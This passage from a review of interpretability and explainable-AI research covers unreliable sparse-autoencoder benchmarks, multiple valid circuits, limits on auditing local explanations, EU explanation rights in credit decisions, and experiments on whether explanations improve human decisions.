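The version that did best at editing is also only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at a right angle to a real concept can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of containing any given concept's exact direction, but a similarity of 0.6 may still be useful. With a stricter limit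 of 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68.

Another weakness of the editing scores is that an edit that does nothing can probably get about half the maximum score, because the score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving others alone. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version, even though it reproduced none of the variation in activity and did no better than guessing on probing.

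In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activity well without finding most of the directions that generated it. This test is stronger evidence of that than the frozen versions, because the true directions were known.

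### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two of the tests delete latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes. When set to delete 500 latents, both tests gave lower scores to autoencoders that had trained longer. On artificial data, one of the tests ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the known directions, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

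The other tests were better but noisy. Chanin scored one autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed, and calculated how large a difference between two single scores must be to exceed the noise. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. Korznikov and colleagues report a gap of 0.03 in probing, which would be within the noise if each figure came from one run, though they averaged three. When Chanin compared close variants of one design, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable probing test used 113 datasets, whereas the original version used five.

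### What a weak benchmark leaves open

If random and trained networks get the same score, the score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found learned concepts. The matching scores do not show that there are none to find, as both Heap's and Korznikov's groups say about their own results. Noisy benchmarks strengthen this point, because noise can hide a real difference as well as create a false one.

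Heap and colleagues also found direct evidence of a difference by measuring how many different words activate each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models latents responded to only one or a few words at every depth. The interpretability score does not reflect this difference because a latent for a single word is as easy to describe as a latent for an idea, and probably easier. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

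A harder problem is that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their latents, according to a finding by Paulo and Belrose that Chanin cites. A random-network control can't determine which autoencoder is right, because all of them may outperform the random networks.

### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

An explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence singles it out. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, identifiability can fail in two ways.

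The first is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. The standard version of BERT has 768 activations per word in each layer. With only 300 sentences, infinitely many linear probes will usually fit the labels perfectly, and they can disagree about a new sentence. More data or a narrower class of probes reduces the problem.

The second is *overdetermination*, in which the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and returns A OR B. If ablation sets a node to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all return X, so all three are perfectly faithful. Testing more inputs cannot separate them, because all three are correct on both possible values of X. Preferring smaller circuits leaves {A} and {B} tied and rejects {A, B}, the only circuit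 that describes the whole network.

Interventions do separate these explanations. If the analyst sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network returns 1. The circuit {B} has no node A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Adding questions can never enlarge the set of explanations that are correct on all of them. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the mechanisms. Researchers have found that ablating an apparently important component of a language model can have little effect, because other components compensate.

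### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that meet the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

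They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that might implement each one. They found perfect fits for both algorithms, in 159 places in total.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

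These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a circuit has few chances to fail. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But the search found different algorithms as well as different versions of one algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

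### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

The search that starts from an algorithm uses the *causal abstraction* framework. For example, a model might have to complete "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then returns the other name. The analyst proposes an *alignment map*, which specifies where the network's activity holds this variable. To test the map, the analyst runs the network on one sentence, replaces the part of its activity that supposedly holds the variable with the value from another sentence, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

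This looks like a demanding test, since it involves real interventions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
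- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input leaves its own pattern, a complex enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and produce a pattern that makes the later layers give the required answer. The map then does the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

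The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task, but the experiments tested them. On sentences like the one about Ann and Bob, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In these experiments, the researchers learned such maps and measured their accuracy on examples kept out of training.

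Linear maps, by contrast, failed on the random models and came close to perfect only with models that had learned the task. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore restores much of the test's value, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, a question that researchers also debated about probes and never settled. A random-network control shows when a map is too powerful, because the map then succeeds on networks that have learned nothing, but it does not settle the question either.

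### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts these problems into four failure modes, each with its own remedy.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimation error*: the result depends on chance or on uncorrected tests | Correlations with sentiment in a random BERT | Corrections, repeated runs, confidence intervals |
| *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly | A sum of separate word scores for "never fails" | Report the remaining error |
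| *Non-identifiability*: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Circuits {A} and {B} | Ask more questions of the network, or report every explanation that fits |
| *Mismatch*: the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about | Probe accuracy as proof that a network computes sentiment | Random-network controls, or a narrower claim |

A larger sample helps with the first failure but not with overdetermined circuits. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four failures. It recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Researchers who get a unique answer by considering only a short list of candidates should present that list as an assumption.

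Random-network controls often take little compute. Explaining a trained network does not require retraining it, and some random versions need only one extra run of the model. Repeating a circuit search on 20 random copies of a large model would take much more compute.

### When several explanations are acceptable

Some philosophers of science do not expect a phenomenon to have only one correct explanation. For example, physicists can describe a pendulum with forces or with energies and get the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss, without fully endorsing, a pragmatic view in which an explanation of a network needs only to help someone predict or control it. On this view, a network can have more than one acceptable explanation.

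Whether {A} and {B} are both acceptable then depends on what the explanation is for. Either one predicts the network's output for every input. But if an engineer relies on {A} and disables that node to stop the behaviour, the behaviour will continue because B still works. The two descriptions of a pendulum don't have this problem, since they agree about what happens under every intervention. An engineer who wants to control a network needs an explanation tested on the interventions they plan to make.

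People who claim that a network uses a particular algorithm need more than this, because their claim is false if the network uses a different one. The pragmatic view still requires controls. A probe on a BERT with random weights might help sort film reviews, but a company that took the probe's accuracy as a reason to pay for a trained BERT could be wasting its money.

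## Checking an explanation from outside

The researchers in earlier sections could run the models they were explaining, and many could also inspect the weights. A refused loan applicant can do neither, and has only one decision and one explanation, both from a company that wants to look fair. The company controls the model and the explanation method, so it can produce a misleading explanation. One applicant has little chance of noticing this, but a group could pool its decisions and explanations and look for contradictions.

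Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people an auditor must sample to check a model's explanations. The auditor, which could be a regulator or a collective of applicants, sees only a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each person received.

### Regions and simple rules

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant x and a simple rule g that should reproduce the model's decision for everyone in that region. For example, in "the lender refuses everyone with a recent default and a low income", the two conditions define the region and the rule is always "refuse". Anchors have this form. LIME and gradients imply a linear rule in some neighbourhood of x, though usually without specifying how far that neighbourhood extends. Shapley values imply neither a region nor a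 rule, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's results do not cover them.

The analysis uses three quantities:

- The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom g and the model f disagree.
- The *explainability loss* is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold such as 10%.
- The *locality*, λ, is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers.

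The threshold γ distinguishes cases that have the same average local loss. An average of 5% could mean that every explanation is wrong for 5% of its region, or that one applicant in ten has an explanation that is wrong for half of its region. With γ at 10%, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

A provider can always get a local loss of zero by shrinking the region until it contains only x, but such an explanation is uninformative.

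### How many people an audit needs

To check one explanation, the auditor has to find other people in its region and compare the model's decisions about them with the rule. The usual 738 people are enough for a 5-point margin. Finding that many takes a sample of about 73,800 people if the region covers 1% of the population, and about 7.4 million if it covers one person in 10,000.

Auditors need a far smaller sample to refute a rule that allows no exceptions, because one counterexample is enough. Suppose a rule covers 1% of applicants and is wrong for at least 10% of them. Then at least one applicant in a thousand is a counterexample, and a random sample of 3,000 applicants has at least a 95% chance of including one.

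Auditors who want to estimate the explainability loss can use the same people to check many explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a sample of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the explainability loss, and ε₁ sets how far a local loss may be from γ, as a fraction of γ, before the auditor has to classify it correctly. With λ at 1%, γ at 10%, ε₁ at 0.5, ε₂ at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the full formula gives 4.2 million people. A tighter count of how many people fall in each region would reduce this to about 380,000.

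An auditor who sees too few people in each region can't always make up for it by combining weak evidence from many regions. Suppose that every explanation of model A is wrong for 10% of its region. For model B, half of the explanations are never wrong and the other half are wrong for 20% of their regions. With γ at 15%, the explainability loss is zero for A and 50% for B. But an auditor who sees only one person per region will find the explanation wrong 10% of the time for both models. Two people per region would reveal the difference, because the explanation is wrong for both people in 1% of regions for A and 2% for B.

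Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models that remain indistinguishable even with several people per region, and the number needed to tell them apart grows as the tolerances shrink. Their lower bound applies when both tolerances equal some ε below 1/48 and λ is much smaller than ε². For any auditing method, there are then a model and a set of explanations for which a sample of

n = 1 / (2592 · ε · λ^(1−8ε))

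people or fewer gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

For ε = 0.01 and a locality of one in a million, the lower bound is about 12,800 people. The upper bound for the same tolerances, with γ at 10% and 95% confidence, is about 180 trillion, so the theorems only loosely constrain the exact number. The two bounds grow at similar rates, however. If every region shrinks to a tenth of its size, the lower bound rises by a factor of 8.3 and the upper bound by 10.

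### Three spheres

An example in the same paper shows how small the regions may have to be. Each applicant has d numerical features and is a point on one of three spheres with a common centre, with a third of the population on each sphere. The model refuses people on the inner and outer spheres and approves those on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which divides the region with a flat boundary. For anyone on the outer sphere, every explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population.

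This happens because a flat boundary can pass between two of the spheres near a single point, but over a wider area the spheres curve across it. With 20 features, an accurate explanation covers at most 3^(−19) of the population, or one person in 1.16 billion. The world's population would supply about seven people for the comparison, and finding 738 would require a population of about 860 billion.

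The published proof wrongly assumes that the points within 60 degrees of a pole make up at most 3^(1−d) of a sphere in d dimensions. In three dimensions they make up a quarter of the sphere, which is more than the bound of a ninth. The result still holds for 20 features. A region that covers more than one person in 1.16 billion must reach at least 22 degrees from its centre on one of the spheres. A region that wide bulges by about 7% of the radius, roughly 100,000 times the gap between the outer and middle spheres, so no flat boundary can follow it.

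The spheres are contrived, and a single rule about distance from the centre would describe the model exactly for everyone. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers have the same problem, since the linear rule implied by one photograph's saliency map would work for almost no other photograph. This is plausible, but they did not measure the locality of any real explanations. They also accept that anchors can be audited on tables with few features. If a lender's rule covers half of all applicants, a sample of about 1,500 is enough to check it.

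Passing such an audit is only a minimum requirement, since a faithful explanation can still mislead the applicant.

### Choosing the questions

An auditor who can submit made-up applications can generate 738 applicants in the relevant region and request their decisions, without waiting for real applicants to fall there. This works whether the region covers 1% of the population or a billionth. But the local loss concerns real people, and a tiny region may contain no records that show what real people there look like. The auditor then has to choose a distribution to draw the applicants from, as LIME does.

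*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies auditors who choose their queries and receive an explanation with each decision. They test whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as a postcode that may stand in for race. The model is sensitive to postcode if it ever gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in postcode. The auditor must detect this sensitivity with probability at least 1 − δ if more than a fraction ε of such pairs get different decisions, and must never report it if none do.

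| Model | What the provider returns | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Decisions only | About ln(1/δ)/ε random pairs |
| Linear | Decision and nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear, d features | Decision and anchor | Proportional to d · ln(2c/ε), for some constant c |
| Decision tree | Decision and path through the tree | Proportional to the number of nodes |

One counterfactual is enough to show which features a linear model uses, because the shortest path to a different decision follows the direction of the model's coefficients. If the nearest counterfactual changes income and debt but not the postcode, the postcode has a coefficient of zero. In the worst case, anchors may add no information beyond the decisions themselves, but in the paper's experiments typical anchors greatly reduced the number of queries. Checking the trees in the experiments also took considerably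 fewer queries than the trees had nodes.

These results assume that the provider answers truthfully, which is what a suspicious applicant doubts. Checking random pairs requires the least trust because it uses only decisions. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, 300 pairs are enough for any model, however many features it has. An auditor can also test a counterfactual by submitting it to see whether the decision changes, and by looking for a closer one.

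An auditor with full access can read a linear model's coefficients directly, or run a verifier on a small network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing complex models requires a third party with more access than applicants have, but leave open what kind of access would be enough. Whatever access the auditor has, they must also make sure that the model they examine is the one that makes the decisions.

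### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

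In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled much of what the information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment that led to the refusal had found her not creditworthy.

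A court in Vienna wanted to know whether CK was entitled to enough information to check the explanation. Its expert thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals that determined those values. The expert thought the company should also list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

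The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step does not qualify. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or grant a right to see other people's scores to check the explanation. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

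The ruling makes explanations easier to understand but does little to help people check them. CK could have used the formula, however unreadable, to recalculate her own score, but she can test a counterfactual only if she can change her data and apply again. The expert's list of scores would have given her roughly the sample that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor receives. Its value would have depended on locality, meaning the share of people in the region an explanation covers. A list of 100,000 people would include about 1,000 from a region that covers 1% of them, but only about ten from one that covers 0.01%.

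The European Union's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it (*Article 86 right to explanation of individual decision making*).

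The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept 2 August 2026 as the act's general starting date, but postponed the classification rules and requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Mondaq lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 formally applies already because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. But it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it much before December 2027, since the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. Systems already in use by that date also appear to stay outside the act until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

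*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. As worded, Article 86 gives people no way to check whether an explanation is true, because it does not let them query the model, inspect it or see decisions about other people.

Public authorities are better placed to check an explanation. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need for their work. The 2026 regulation lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation made under the AI Act. It also lets the Commission's AI Office order access to the systems it supervises. If CK's data protection authority obtained the company's model, it could recalculate her score and test the explanation on 738 other people in the explanation's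 region.

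## How people read explanations

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Researchers have studied analysts who choose between explanation methods, scholars who publish the results, and people who use an AI's advice to make decisions.

### When methods disagree

An analyst who runs two explanation methods on the same prediction often gets conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them conflict. They then compared six methods on four datasets.

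For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. The methods agreed better on which five features mattered most, but this means little because there were only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. That measure is strict, since adding one word to the top of one of two identical lists would reduce the score to zero. Rank correlations over all the words were higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

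Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's risk by 2 points for every extra 1,000 of income, and the applicant earns 5,000 less than the baseline. The gradient for income is −2 points per 1,000, and the integrated-gradients score is +10 points. Both are correct, but an analyst who reads each as "the effect of income" will see a contradiction.

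Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and the slope-times-value method 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. An analyst who chooses by intuition will discard any explanation that reveals something unexpected about the model, which defeats much of the purpose of explaining it. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed an arbitrary rule or no rule for resolving conflicts at work, but this figure comes from only 14 people, two of whom proposed measuring fidelity.

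*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This removes the disagreement by changing the model, but it does not establish which explanation was right.

### Scores taken as facts about the world

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome, such as why customers leave, and not just about the model. The rate was 16% for the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% for the rest.

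In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP values are proportional to its value minus its mean, so they average zero over the whole comparison group whether the feature raises or lowers the outcome. This undermines the claim that features with positive average SHAP values have positive effects on the outcome.

To test more careful readings, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, so that they knew the true effects, and trained the best model they could find for each dataset. They then checked whether a feature's score moved in the same direction as the true outcome when the feature changed, and whether each method ranked the features as it did when applied to the true process. SHAP and LIME both did well on average. But in the worst datasets, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.5 with its ranking for the true process, and LIME got the direction right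 only about half the time.

These conditions were favourable because the simulations had no hidden causes. The second question was also lenient, since it used SHAP's own definition of importance and was only about whether the model had learned the true process well enough.

Wang and colleagues identify some conditions that make this reading less risky, but none that make it safe. The model must be accurate. An increase of 5 percentage points in accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's score for direction, which runs from 0 to 1. But accuracy was not enough, since in one dataset ten models with accuracies within 3 points of one another ranked the same feature anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20. Strong correlations between features were the main property of the data that made explanations less reliable.

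An analyst can measure the remaining risk by training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. Across the simulated datasets, agreement between the models' feature rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with how well SHAP recovered the true ranking. The correlation was only 0.33 for whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, so the check gives much less protection against errors of direction. Agreement between the models' predictions gave almost no information about the rankings.

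Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations should suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurants' survival, then estimated the effects with a causal inference method.

### Seeing how a model works

Readable models avoid disagreements between explanation methods, but people may still use them badly. The main early evidence is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the regression's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with rare exceptions, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came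 from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were much better at guessing what it would predict. The test statistics imply an advantage of nearly 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

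The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this coefficient corrected the mistake less than people who could not. The difference was about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second, which used prices typical of the United States as a whole.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing its coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the coefficients made people who got no warning correct the model less, by 0.35 to 0.37 standard deviations, but it made no significant difference among those who were warned. The researchers attribute the smaller corrections to the extra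 numbers distracting people from the apartment itself.

The coefficients did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would misprice. An analyst who studies a model in advance can therefore benefit from seeing its workings, even if a person making one decision after another does not. The experiments also used only one simple model and participants with no special expertise.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

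Later trials mostly added explanations to AI advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified cases. The effects below are differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
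| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The second comparison, with 7,706 participants, isolates what explanations add. It found an effect size of 0.09. If accuracy is normally distributed, this means a random person with explanations would be more accurate than a random person without them about 53% of the time. The best studies do not clearly show any benefit. The effects of feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

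Explanations can make people's answers more accurate even if people don't understand them. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. They gain eight correct answers and lose two, so their accuracy rises by 6 points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Studies therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

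*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that written explanations of an AI's diagnoses raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other formats did. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the diagnosis alone, and often made people more confident in wrong answers. The explanations seem to have persuaded lay people more than informed them, since people moved towards the AI's answer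 whether it was right or wrong.

Physicians resisted wrong advice better. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the explanations brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments corrected the model better after making their own estimates.

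A field experiment with the innovation programme MIT Solve also found that written reasons can persuade without improving decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals on health equity, either unaided, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and reasons. The paper was first titled *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), but its later conclusions are less favourable. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations alone improved decisions, while adding reasons made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions. People accepted more recommendations to reject proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's view is also a judgement, so these rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

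The written reasons in both trials came from language models, which can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. This text does not necessarily describe how a model reached its output, and the guarantees for attributions and sufficient sets do not apply to it.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Many studies record over-reliance whenever someone follows advice that turns out to be wrong. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman objects in a blog post that this measure penalizes rational decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of a group of cases, and the user, who cannot tell these cases apart, would be right in 70% on their own. The user's best policy is to follow the AI every time, but this measure would record over-reliance in 10% of the cases.

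A lay person looking at a skin lesion may see no sign that the system's advice is wrong, so part of the loss from wrong advice could reflect reasonable trust in a system that is usually right. This objection applies less to the apartment experiments, because participants could see that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms.

### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have helped more when users had knowledge of their own to compare them with. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which domain experts with a financial incentive to do well made predictions and could delegate any case to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. Their task of deciding who should handle a case differs from judging whether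 one piece of advice is right.

Knowledge of this kind matters most where people notice things that the model misses. In the dermatology trial, the AI did better than people on subtle cases but worse when images contained atypical features or unrelated artifacts, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

Users can also learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis. They compared each team of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. This standard is stricter than Haag's, because a team can do better with explanations and still do worse than the AI alone.

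Teams with explanations but no feedback fell short of this standard by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Teams with both beat it by 0.30, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from conditions with feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap. Feedback is also unlikely to help with rare cases. Participants in the first apartment experiment saw the true prices of ten ordinary apartments during training, which taught them nothing about an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

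A loan officer who reads that a recent default led to a refusal can check the file for the default. The officer cannot check a SHAP score of 12 points for card balances in the same way, because the score comes from an average over hypothetical applicants, which the officer cannot observe. Neither explanation shows whether the applicant would have repaid.

Some people prefer not to look at explanations. In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real $10,000 loan requests alongside an AI's risk assessments. They could ask why the AI considered one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed an effect of race or gender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that participants skipped the explanations most often when their bonuses depended on repayment.
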